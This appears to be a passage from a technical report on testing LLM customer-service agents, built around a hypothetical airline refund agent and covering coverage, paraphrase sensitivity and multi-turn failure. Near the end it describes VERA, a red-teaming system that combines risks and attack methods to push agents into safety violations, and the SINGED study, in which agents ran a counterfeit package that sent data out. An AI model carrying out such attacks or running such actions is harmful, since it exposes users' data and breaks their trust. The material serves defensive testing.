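These experiments did not test a language model, and they used text only to label pictures. For the refund agent, the categories could be the kind of request, the fare and the tone, and a model could write the messages. Full coverage would then show that, for every region of the space those categories define, either the tests had reached it or the Gaussian process could make a confident estimate for it. The estimate is good only if messages that lie close together succeed or fail together. The digit experiment suggests what happens when they don't. It also showed that the spacing of the coordinates matters. Martin and colleagues attribute their better result on the missing color to the embedding model, which places the names of digits closer together than the names of colors. That spacing is unrelated to how difficult the images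 are for the classifier.

### Messages that differ in one decisive word

Suppose a customer's return flight is refundable and the outbound flight is not. The customer could write "Please refund the return flight only" or "Please refund the outbound flight only". Both messages come from the same booking and fall in the same one of the 108 classes, and their embeddings are probably very close, but the agent should grant the first request and refuse the second. A tester who tried only the first message would not find out that an agent overlooks the word "outbound" and fails on the second. Rewording a message, by contrast, changes neither its meaning nor the correct action.

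Some test tools make the gap worse by removing near-duplicates. Both studies by Sorokin and colleagues discard a message if its embedding has a similarity above 0.8 to that of an earlier one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. This saves money and makes the tests more varied, but it can discard a message that differs from an earlier one by a single decisive word. Testers can get around this by writing such pairs deliberately and exempting them from the filter.

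Two driving scenes can also be almost identical except for a decisive detail, such as whether a light is red or green. Engineers know in advance that the color of the light matters, so they make it a parameter. In a customer's message, the decisive word might be a date, a name, "not" or "only", depending on the rest of the sentence, so engineers can't add a fixed parameter for it.

### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

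Researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside the model. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that respond strongly to at least one test, much as code coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether neuron coverage rises when a test set contains failures. They made small changes to 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly. Some changes left the model's answer the same, and others caused an error. For example, changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made a model judge two different questions equivalent.

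Ren and colleagues found that adding the failing inputs raised coverage only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding the harmless ones, averaged over seven coverage measures. BERT, an older language model, had already reached 100% on the loosest setting before they added any failing inputs. Coverage usually rose with the variety of the inputs, and they conclude that the measures are reasonable for checking simple diversity but largely ineffective for revealing errors. The models they tested were fairly old and small (Llama-2 was among the newest), but there is no obvious reason the measures would be more informative on a larger network. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that neuron measures rise even when the added inputs are irrelevant, and propose counting only internal signals associated with harmful requests.

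*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It measured how well tests for code written by language models covered the prompt that described the code. Test sets with higher coverage found more faults, even after controlling for the number of tests. On two benchmarks, tests guided by prompt coverage found 31 and 28 faults that tests guided by code coverage missed, and missed 4 and 5 that those tests found. A prompt for a program is a short list of requirements, which makes it a better target for coverage than everything a customer might type. The nearest equivalent for the refund agent is its policy document, and covering each clause seems more promising than covering regions of language.

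Coverage also doesn't measure whether the oracle works. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), tests written by language models triggered between 25% and 78% of the faults in generated code but detected at most 10%. Similarly, a conversation that makes the model misstate the refund policy is of no use if the judge accepts the misstatement.

### Whether a declared scope gives text a boundary

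Some boundaries of text input are measurable, since software can check a message's length, its language, and whether the sender is logged in. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) reports on a contest to find questions for which a car-manual assistant omitted a safety warning. The organizers accepted only questions with fewer than 25 words, each of which had to be in an English spelling dictionary, and both limits are easy to check.

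These limits still allow many short English messages that have nothing to do with car manuals, so a software check that a message meets them does not establish that it is part of the task. An airline could not use the same limits, because its customers misspell words and paste in long emails.

The manual's finite list of warnings allowed a more useful measure of coverage, the share of warnings for which a tool found failures. ATLAS, the winning tool, kept track of the warnings it had already tried and gave priority to new ones. This helped it find failures for 54% of the warnings on average, compared with about 41% for a baseline that chose warnings at random. ATLAS also tried to vary the wording of its questions, but its failing questions were no more varied than the baseline's (about 83% against 85%, measured by clusters).

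The refund agent's scope narrows its problem in the same way. Customers can write anything, but the agent has only four tools, and the airline's database holds four of the five facts that define the 108 classes. Those four (cabin, time of booking, membership tier and insurance) make 36 combinations. Testers can cover all of them and use code to check each payment against the rules. The airline could also build the rules for these combinations into the refund tool, so that it rejects a forbidden payment whatever the customer wrote. Testers could then check that part of the policy exhaustively, as they would with a web form. The agent would still have to learn the reason for cancelling from the customer's words, and it could still misstate the policy in the chat.

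## Whether one tested wording stands for its rewordings

A suite for the refund agent might contain the message "Please refund my flight to Denver, I have to work that day." If the agent handles it correctly, the tester records a pass for that situation, not just for that sentence. This assumes that the agent would also have handled "hi so work messed up my rota and I can't do Denver anymore, what are my options". Without that assumption, each test of free text would be evidence only about its exact wording.

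Paraphrase sensitivity is how much results change when someone rewords an input without changing its meaning. Two wordings of the same request should get the same treatment, so if the agent pays one customer and refuses the other, one of those decisions is wrong.

### Ways to measure paraphrase sensitivity

The simplest measure is the spread. Testers run the same questions with several versions of a prompt and subtract the lowest accuracy from the highest. The spread cannot shrink as they add versions, and one odd version can produce most of it. Some researchers therefore report the standard deviation of the accuracies instead.

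*What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) uses two measures for classification tasks. Sensitivity is how much the model's probabilities for one item change when the prompt changes. Consistency is how similar the probabilities are for items in the same class. Suppose the refund agent had to label each request "pay" or "refuse". Sensitivity would be high if the probability of "pay" for one eligible customer ranged from 90% to 40% as the airline reworded its instructions. Consistency would be low if two equally eligible customers got 90% and 40%.

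Worst-case accuracy is stricter. A question counts as correct only if the model answers the original and every rewording correctly.

These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent. Suppose an agent is tested on ten scenarios with ten wordings each, and it fails scenario 1 only in its first wording, scenario 2 only in its second, and so on. If each set of wordings contains one wording per scenario, with the first set containing all the first wordings, the agent's accuracy is 90% on every set, so the spread and the standard deviation are both zero. Its worst-case accuracy is also zero, because it fails every scenario in one of its wordings. Much of the dispute about paraphrase sensitivity comes from this difference between the measures.

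### Early experiments on format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts that contained a few solved examples. Each example had labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", and they varied the capitalization, separators and spacing. With ten random layouts for each of 53 classification tasks, the median difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest difference was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. Differences were still substantial for larger models and models trained to follow instructions.

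Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character between the solved examples, trying 30 different ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, varied by 18 to 29 percentage points for three small models and by 16 points for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o scored 79% with an "@" between the examples and 33% with a question mark.

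That 46-point spread overstates how unstable GPT-4o was, because its scores over all 30 characters averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the question mark was an outlier. The effect also depended on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the four open models had spreads of 1.8 to 10.5 points. Telling the model which character separated the examples raised average scores on all three benchmarks.

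Both experiments varied something that the developer controls, whereas customers choose the wording of their requests. The airline's software lays out the booking record and the policy passages the same way for every customer. Layout therefore matters mainly when the airline's engineers change it, and then they need to test again.

### Rewording the question itself

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks (school mathematics, MMLU, and harder mathematics) and had a language model reword each one in different ways, such as more politely, as a story, in the voice of a farmer or detective, or as a chain of smaller questions. A second model discarded any version whose correct answer had changed, which left about 20 versions per problem. Eight open models answered every version, with random sampling turned off, and a third model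 marked the answers.

Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the school mathematics problems as originally worded, but 38.2% when it had to get every version of a problem right. It therefore failed at least one rewording of about 59% of the problems it had solved as originally worded.

A worst-case score near 38% is compatible with a low failure rate on any one wording, since an agent that failed 5% of wordings at random would pass 20 in a row only 36% of the time. Still, a tester who records a pass after trying one wording is claiming that the agent handles the scenario however it is worded, and for most of Phi-4's passes that claim was false.

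Across all eight models, turning a problem into a chain of questions broke 49% of previously correct answers, storytelling broke 28%, and extra blank space broke 12%. The harmful rewordings were largely the same from model to model, so testers might learn from one model which rewordings to try on the next. A model's confidence was a poor predictor of whether its answer would stay correct, since rewordings broke 18.5% of the answers that models had given with the highest confidence.

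Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. This is partly because a model that already scores 93% can gain at most seven points but could lose up to 93.

The main doubt about the study is whether the rewordings kept their meaning. Models wrote them, checked them and marked the answers, and no person reviewed a sample. The list of changes includes removing content and adding ambiguity, which seem to risk changing the meaning even with a filter. When Thakur and colleagues swapped in other models for those three jobs, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 46% to between 34% and 36%. The ranking of the tested models barely changed, but this comparison would not reveal errors that all the checking models miss.

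The same doubt applies to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), which tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on reworded medical exam questions. The models mostly tolerated synonyms but often failed when sentences were reordered or misleading cues were added. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough and a barrel chest. When the vocabulary changed, it kept the diagnosis but ignored the required output format, and when the sentence structure changed, it diagnosed fluid in the lungs. However, the synonym method replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope", so some of the failures may be reasonable responses to a damaged question. The models are also old, so the study provides little evidence about an agent launched in 2026.

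### The case that scoring causes most of the variation

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have mistaken a fault in their scoring for a fault in the models. Older scoring methods look for an exact string or compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options. If a change of wording leads the model to answer "the second option" instead of "B", these methods can mark a correct answer wrong.

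One study tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions around each question, and scored the answers both with older methods and with a language model as judge. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 versions was 28 points with the older method and 0.5 points with the judge. The judge also made the ranking of the open models steadier, raising the average correlation between rankings under different versions from 0.30 to 0.92.

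On a set of mathematics problems, the researchers used code instead of the judge to recognize equivalent expressions, and the results were just as stable. Code can also check the refund agent's work, since looking up the payment in the database gives the same result however the agent phrases its reply.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 versions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. They present this as evidence of stability, and for comparing models it is. A tester might focus on the other 27%, where the result depended on the version even with careful human marking. On the hardest science questions the figure was 48%.

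| | What changed | Who or what scored the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Layout of the prompt | Probabilities of the listed options | Median spread of 7.5 points |
| Su and colleagues | One character between examples | Standard leaderboard code | Spread of 16 to 46 points on MMLU, 2 to 10 on ARC-Challenge |
| Hua and colleagues | Instructions around the question | Model judge, checked by people | Result changed for 27% of questions |
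| Thakur and colleagues | The question itself | Model judge | Result changed for 67% of problems |

Rigid scoring probably inflated the early format results, since Sclar and colleagues used the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize. It can't explain the gap between 27% and 67%, because neither figure depends on matching strings. The gap more likely exists because Thakur and colleagues made heavier changes, applied them to the question instead of the instructions, and used somewhat different models and harder mathematics. A customer's message resembles the question more than the instructions. But rewriting the question as a computer program was among the most damaging changes, and few customers will ask for a refund that way.

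### Requests to agents that use tools

Most of this evidence comes from exam questions. The closest case to the refund agent is *Lost in the Request* (2026), which tested email assistants on requests in different styles and dialects. Indirect requests hurt performance most consistently, and the assistants failed mainly by leaving out actions they should have taken.

An airline customer entitled to a refund might write "I don't suppose there's anything to be done about tomorrow's flight?" and get only sympathy from the agent. This is a failure, but it isn't one of the three the airline has defined, so a test suite built around those three would record a pass. The airline could then conclude that rewording makes no difference. To measure paraphrase sensitivity properly, testers also need to count refunds that the agent should have paid and didn't.

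*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that tools made models more accurate on tasks that a program can solve, but also made comparisons with models working without tools more sensitive to the prompt's wording. A different way of calling the tool removed the extra sensitivity for questions about molecules in the groups tested, but the sensitivity persisted for questions about graphs. Because the tool interface affects sensitivity to wording, a result for one agent is weak evidence about another that uses the same model.

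### Errors of model judges

If the airline uses a model to check for misstatements of policy, that model's verdicts can also depend on how its instructions are worded.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models the same judging tasks with an original set of instructions and four rewordings that people had checked asked for the same thing. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.89 across repeat runs with identical instructions. Across the rewordings, it averaged 0.40 in their results table, though they report 0.24 in the text. Ten human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

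This need not contradict Hua and colleagues, whose judge agreed closely with people, because they kept the judge's instructions essentially fixed and gave it the correct answer to compare against. Many of the tasks in the later study had no correct answer, such as rating how interesting a reply was. Judges were steadier when they checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence, with an average kappa of 0.69. The airline can set up its judge this way by supplying the relevant policy clause and asking a narrow question about it.

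Subasic and colleagues recommend asking the judge in several wordings and accepting a verdict only if more than half of the wordings produce it. This raised the correlation with human ratings on all three datasets they checked, but it leaves cases without a majority unscored. When they filled those gaps with an average, the method beat a plain average of the five verdicts on only one dataset. Much of the gain may therefore come from dropping difficult cases, and in a test suite a person should read those conversations.

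A judge can flag a sound conversation or miss a real failure, and these errors have different consequences. Suppose the agent misstates the policy in one conversation per 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1% of sound conversations. In 3,000 tests, the airline would see about 30 false alarms and three real failures. Staff can identify the false alarms by reading every flagged conversation.

Failures the judge misses are harder to deal with because nobody reads those conversations. If the judge catches a share s of real failures, a run of n tests with no flagged failure supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/(n × s) instead of the usual 3/n. With 3,000 tests, the limit rises from one in 1,000 to one in 800 if the judge catches 80% of failures, and to one in 500 if it catches half. The airline can estimate s by planting false policy statements in old transcripts and counting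 how many the judge finds, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The judge's instructions should be worded the same way in this check as in the test suite.

### How many tests a set of rewordings is worth

Suppose the airline writes ten wordings of each of its 300 scenarios. The suite contains 3,000 tests, but the agent's results on the ten wordings of one request are likely to be similar. Statisticians who survey several people in each household face the same problem and correct for it with the design effect.

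Let m be the number of scenarios, k the number of wordings of each, and ρ the correlation between the results of two wordings of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, the wordings are as informative as separate scenarios. If ρ is 1, they always pass or fail together. Let v be the variance of a single result. The average of n independent results has variance v/n. The average of k results from one scenario has a larger variance, because it includes k(k − 1) covariance terms of size ρv:

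(kv + k(k − 1)ρv) / k² = (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging over m scenarios divides this by m. Setting the result equal to v/n_eff gives the number of independent tests that would be equally precise:

n_eff = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 300 scenarios, ten wordings and ρ = 0.6, the denominator is 6.4, and the 3,000 tests count as about 469. A run without failures then supports a limit of about one failure in 156 conversations, compared with one in 1,000 if the tests were independent. At a million conversations a month, the limits are 6,400 failures and 1,000. (The formula concerns the variance of an average. For a clean run with rare failures, it gives a limit that is if anything too cautious.)

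Extra wordings soon add little, because n_eff approaches m/ρ as k grows. With ρ = 0.6, 300 scenarios can't be equivalent to more than 500 independent tests, however many rewordings the airline adds. The table shows n_eff for different ways of dividing 3,000 tests between scenarios and wordings.

| Design | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, 10 wordings each | 1,071 | 469 | 330 |
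| 600 scenarios, 5 wordings each | 1,667 | 882 | 652 |
| 1,500 scenarios, 2 wordings each | 2,500 | 1,875 | 1,579 |
| 3,000 scenarios, 1 wording each | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The value of ρ also measures how well one wording represents the others. When ρ is near 1, a pass on one wording is good evidence about the rest, so testing more wordings adds little information. Testing more wordings is worthwhile when ρ is near 0, because a pass on one is then weak evidence about the next.

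Published results give a rough idea of the size of ρ. For pass/fail results, Fleiss' kappa is practically the same quantity. In the human marking by Hua and colleagues, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 across the six benchmarks, which would make the airline's 3,000 tests equivalent to about 370 to 430 independent ones. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) reports lower figures for a different kind of task. Five models estimated quantities such as travel times and costs, giving 25 answers to each of ten wordings of every request. What the user wanted explained about 20% of the variance in the answers of the two smaller models and about 50% for the three larger ones. The rest came from wording and from random variation between runs. Open-ended estimates vary more than decisions with one correct answer, so the range of 0.67 to 0.79 is probably closer to the refund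 agent, at least for ordinary failures.

### Why a clean suite cannot reveal the correlation

The airline can't estimate ρ from its own tests if the agent passed all 3,000. The correlation describes whether failures cluster in the same scenarios. With no failures, the variance and covariance are both zero, so the estimate is zero divided by zero. The airline could get a clean run whether rare failures were scattered across wordings or concentrated in a few scenarios it never wrote.

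Two or three failures would not narrow down ρ much. If three failures all occurred in one scenario, ρ would probably be above zero, but almost any value from moderate to 1 would fit.

The airline would find it hard to justify using a ρ estimated from more common faults, such as looking up the wrong booking, for disclosures of customer data, because ρ depends on what causes the fault. A fault that depends on an unusual kind of ticket would appear in almost every wording, while a fault set off by a particular phrase would appear in one. A cautious tester takes ρ to be 1 and counts scenarios instead of tests. The 300 scenarios then support an upper limit of one failure in 100 conversations.

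### What to sample first

Repeat runs of the same input add a third level to the suite. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents given identical requests usually called the same tools in the same order but varied more in the details they passed to them. If S, W and R are the variances due to scenarios, wordings and repeat runs, and the airline runs each wording r times, the variance of the average result is

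S/m + W/(mk) + R/(mkr)

Adding scenarios shrinks all three terms, adding wordings shrinks the last two, and adding repeat runs shrinks only the last. If S, W and R make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the total, 300 scenarios with ten wordings each are equivalent to 469 independent tests, while 300 scenarios with one wording and ten repeat runs each are equivalent to about 330.

The best way to set an upper limit on the failure rate is therefore to use a new scenario for every test. Conversations drawn at random from real use do this automatically, since each customer brings their own situation and wording. Before launch, a new scenario may take much more work than a new wording, because someone has to set up a booking and work out the right answer. If it takes c times as much work, the most efficient number of wordings per scenario is √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ). With c = 20 and ρ = 0.6, that is about four.

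Finding the scenarios that fail in some wordings takes more wordings of each. Thakur and colleagues found that one rewording exposed 30% of the problems whose result could change, five exposed 74% and ten exposed 93%. An airline could give most scenarios one to four wordings and give ten to those where a mistake would be most serious, including indirect requests and the dialects its customers use. Repeat runs are most useful after a failure, when engineers need to know whether that wording fails every time or only occasionally.

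## How the space grows with conversation turns and agent steps

A customer may send the refund agent ten messages before getting a final answer, and the agent may call several tools along the way. A conversation's trajectory is its full sequence of turns, tool calls and tool results.

### Counting trajectories

Suppose each customer turn does one of five things: supplies a fact, asks a question, corrects an earlier statement, objects to a refusal, or raises a new request. Ten turns then allow 5^10 = 9,765,625 sequences, before any variation in wording. Even if no two conversations followed the same sequence, the airline would need almost ten months of traffic to see them all. Some sequences make no sense, such as those where a customer objects to a refusal before receiving one, but discarding 99% of the total would still leave about 98,000.

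Tool results and retrieved text add branches that the tester does not control in real use. If each turn includes a booking lookup that can succeed, fail or time out, there are 15 branches per turn and about 577 billion sequences over ten turns. If the policy search can also return either of two passages, there are about 590 trillion. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the simulated customer can also call tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). Conversations can run longer than ten turns, and *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) allows up to 30 on the same benchmark.

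A covering array could fit every pair of customer moves at every pair of turns into a few dozen scripts. But the scripts would fix those moves in advance, while a real customer's sixth message depends on the agent's fifth reply.

In operational testing, a whole conversation counts as one draw, whether it lasts one turn or 30, so this growth does not affect the zero-failure bound. It is a problem for testers who have to write the conversations themselves, because each run of a script follows only one path.

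### Errors that compound over steps

A long task can fail often even if only one sequence of steps is possible. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and nothing repairs them, it has a 0.99^50, or about 60%, chance of completing 50 steps without an error. An agent that never made an error would succeed on all 9.8 million sequences. The number of sequences therefore determines how many tests it would take to try them all, but not how often the agent fails.

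A tester who checks single turns must also account for how the risk of failure adds up over a conversation. Suppose the tester finds no failures in 3,000 turns drawn from real conversations, which supports an upper limit of one failure per 1,000 turns. Up to one in 100 ten-turn conversations could then fail, or 10,000 a month for the refund agent. Finding no failures in 3,000 whole conversations would support a limit of 1,000 failures a month.

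The 60% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. The table uses an average error rate of 1% per step, but in the last two rows that rate applies only while the agent is on track.

| Assumption about the errors | Chance that a 50-step task ends wrong |
|---|---|
| All errors fall in the same few runs | 1% |
| Independent, never repaired | 39.5% |
| No run contains more than one error, never repaired | 50% |
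| 5% chance of repair at each later step | 16% |
| 20% chance of repair at each later step | 5% |

The repair rows come from a simple model. An agent on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and an agent off track recovers with probability r. After n steps, the chance of being off track is

e/(e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)^n)

Repair helps only with errors the agent can undo. An agent that opens the wrong booking can look up the right one, but if it discloses another customer's travel plans, it cannot undo the disclosure.

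The calculation also does not require independence if the 99% is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. These conditional probabilities multiply, so the chance of an error-free 50-step run is exactly 0.99^50. The difficulty is measuring the success rate at the 40th step, which cannot be learned from testing the first step.

### Information that arrives over several turns

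Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared how models performed on the same tasks when the instructions came in one message and when they were spread over several. They split 600 instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and gives the numbers in later turns.

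Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times across six kinds of task, including writing code and calling software tools. Performance fell by 39% on average when the instruction was split across several messages. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording needed to split the instructions explains little of the loss. GPT-4.1 got 94.7% of the tool-calling tasks right from complete instructions and 62.9% from split ones.

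Most of the loss came from inconsistency. When instructions were split, a model's score in its best runs fell by 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Even with random sampling turned off, GPT-4o's gap was about 32 points for split instructions, compared with 2.8 for complete ones.

The models tended to guess missing details, propose an answer too early and then build on it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models can do the tasks but fail because they misinterpret what the user wants. Their method, which *SeDT* (2026) describes as rebuilding a single instruction from the conversation, significantly reduced the drop in performance.

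The set-up was harsh because many customers would give their booking reference and reason in one message. But it was also lenient, since it counted a conversation as a success as soon as any answer was correct, whereas the refund agent fails as soon as it makes one wrongful payment.

Newer models still show the effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison on 627 instructions with five models. Splitting the instruction lowered the score by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 scored best on complete instructions but did not have the smallest drop, so a single-message test is a poor guide to which model's score will drop least in conversation.

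The refund agent also has to search policy documents, a case Handa and Azad (2026) studied in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* They converted 750 questions into conversations and ran 1.5 million simulations with ten models and seven retrieval methods, plus a setting without retrieval. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points and Gemma-4-31B only 0.7, although Gemma's variation between runs nearly doubled.

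Part of this loss came from sensitivity to paraphrase. With an ordinary embedding search, rewording the question caused a 7.2-point drop, and spreading it over several turns recovered 1.2 points because the system searched more than once. Retrieval did not account for all of the loss, since the multi-turn version still scored 11.6 points lower than the single-message version when both had found every supporting passage.

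### Recovery from earlier mistakes

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies cause its later failures. They took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when given the complete instruction, replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", and let the model continue with the same user messages. In 76 (48.4%) of the 157 conversations scored as pass or fail, replacing a single reply turned the failure into a success.

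Chance accounts for some of these reversals. Each conversation offered about six replies to edit. When the researchers ran 60 of the strongest edits three times each, 17 gave different kinds of results across the runs. The experiment is still good evidence against independence, because the chance of a correct final answer depended on what the model had written earlier. Most replies made no difference, and those near the end were no more likely to matter than earlier ones, so a tester can't just check the last few turns.

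### Repeated trials on customer-service benchmarks

*τ-bench* tests agents over whole conversations. A language model plays the customer, and code compares the final database with the correct one. The benchmark's pass^k measure is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate for one task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n attempts. Six successes in eight attempts give a pass^4 of 15/70, or about 21%.

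Two agents can each succeed in half of their attempts but have very different pass^8 scores. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 50%, while an agent with an even chance on every task has a pass^8 of 0.4%. The measure therefore helps to show whether failures are tied to particular tasks or vary from run to run.

In the original 2024 experiments, GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail domain was below 25%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 airline tasks with the same supporting software. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54%, GPT-5 (at medium reasoning effort) 30% and DeepSeek R1 10%. With only 50 tasks, the top score has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. All of these models are more than a year old.

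Developers still use τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model developer's report, the benchmark's airline tasks contained incorrect reference answers, so the developer used a corrected version and averaged the results of eight runs.

Even with a perfect pass^8 score, the airline's agent could fail many times in deployment. An agent that fails a task once in 100 attempts on average has a 92% chance of passing eight in a row, but would fail about 10,000 times in a million conversations.

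### Combining risks, attacks and environments

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a system that generates safety tests by combining risks, attack methods and environments such as email or payment services. VERA built lists of 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments from about 800 research papers, which give 286,440 possible combinations. It sampled ten environments for each pair of risk and method, then dropped impossible or duplicate combinations, leaving 39,078 candidate goals. Compiling and filtering reduced these to 1,600 runnable cases, about 0.6% of the possible combinations.

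Each test case in VERA has a goal, a starting state and a program that checks whether the violation happened. VERA has a second agent play the user and adapt to the replies and tool calls, for at most ten turns, instead of enumerating trajectories. Two runs of the same case can therefore take different paths, so the number of cases does not measure how many paths the tests have reached.

VERA's checking program checks the final state of the environment first, then the tool calls, and checks the agent's words only when the words themselves are the violation. VERA caused the intended violation in 90.6% of attacks through user messages alone, averaged over four agent frameworks, and in 93.9% when it could also alter tool results. As with other searches for failures, these rates do not estimate how often ordinary customers would encounter one. VERA also skips the check when the attacking agent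 reports failure, so it would miss a violation that agent overlooked.

The airline could combine its three failures, four tools and a list of customer tactics in the same way. This would be a good way to find weak points before launch, but each case would need several runs.

### Correct results reached by unsafe steps

An agent can also produce the right result in an unacceptable way. In *SINGED* (2026), Xu, Liang and colleagues asked agents to do ordinary tasks, such as removing personal details from a document, using one of three software packages. All three produced identical output, but one was a counterfeit that also did something forbidden, such as sending data out.

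In the first experiment, all 180 outputs were correct, but the agents had run the counterfeit 27 times. A test that reads only the output can't distinguish a safe run from an unsafe run with the same output. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be opening a stranger's booking, noticing the mistake, and then issuing the correct refund. The refund record would look the same as after a proper lookup, and only the log of tool calls would show the problem.

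Agents ran the counterfeit in 27 of 60 trials when it came first in the list and never when it came second or third. The overall failure rate of 15% therefore averages 45% in the first position and zero in the other two, and repeating the test only in the second or third position would have found no failures. In all 27 failures, the agent had inspected only one package. When the researchers told agents to compare all three, failures with the counterfeit in first place fell from 27 to zero, although comparison worked less well when the harmful code was deeper in the package.

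Seven model releases that had never run the counterfeit package when safe alternatives were available ran it in 55 of 175 trials when it was the only option. Their earlier results showed that they chose well between packages, but not that they would refuse a bad one.

### Testing states instead of histories

An engineer might reply that the refund agent shouldn't need the whole history. If its behavior depends only on a few facts, such as the type of booking and whether it has checked the customer's identity, testers can try each combination of facts instead of every path that leads to it.

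A short summary s(h) of a history h is sufficient if the agent has the same probabilities for its next action after any two histories with the same summary, whatever the customer writes next. Suppose a sufficient summary for the refund agent consists of the booking class, which is one of 108, and three yes-or-no facts: whether the agent has checked the customer's identity, given an answer and paid a refund. That makes 864 states. With five possible customer moves in each, there are 4,320 situations to test, compared with more than a billion ten-turn sequences across the 108 classes.

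The airline's database does behave this way. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* models the tasks in τ-bench as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, and the agent sees only part of the state. The process describes the agent's surroundings, but a language model that reads the whole transcript can respond to anything in it.

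Engineers can make the reply hold by limiting what the model reads:

- If the agent answers one request in one or two turns, there is little history to affect it.
- If the software starts a fresh context after each request, nothing from an earlier request can influence a later one.
- If a program stores the facts in fields and gives the model only those fields and the latest message, the model can't respond to the rest of the transcript.

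The fields have to hold everything relevant. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) found that in about half of the conversations it studied, some part of the request appeared only in earlier messages. If a customer says at the start that only the return flight should be refunded, and the program has no field for that, the agent loses the information. The model also usually fills in the fields, so a single misreading of "outbound" can persist for the rest of the conversation.

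When the model reads the full transcript, the evidence is against the reply. Laban and Hayashi's experiment tests the reply almost directly, because the model ends up with the same facts however they arrive. Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating the facts, either once at the end or at every turn. The table gives the average scores on four kinds of task.

| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
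|---|---|---|
| Complete original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, earlier ones repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Repetition recovered only part of the loss, so the model's behavior also depended on the rest of the transcript. But Handa and Azad found that restating the earlier messages recovered the full loss in some retrieval systems. Those systems used a language model to pick out the key names or terms before searching.

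Further evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who replaced all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and kept every user message. The result changed in about 26% of the 1,924 conversations with a pass/fail result, with 303 going from failure to success and 195 from success to failure. Padding the replacements to the original length gave similar improvements. Some of the changes are random variation, and some of the deleted replies contained useful work, such as code the model had already written. An adequate summary would therefore have to include what the agent said as well as what the customer said. For example, if the refund agent wrongly tells a customer in its second reply that the fare is refundable, the customer may quote this back in the sixth turn, but none of the fields that define the 864 states records the agent's statement.

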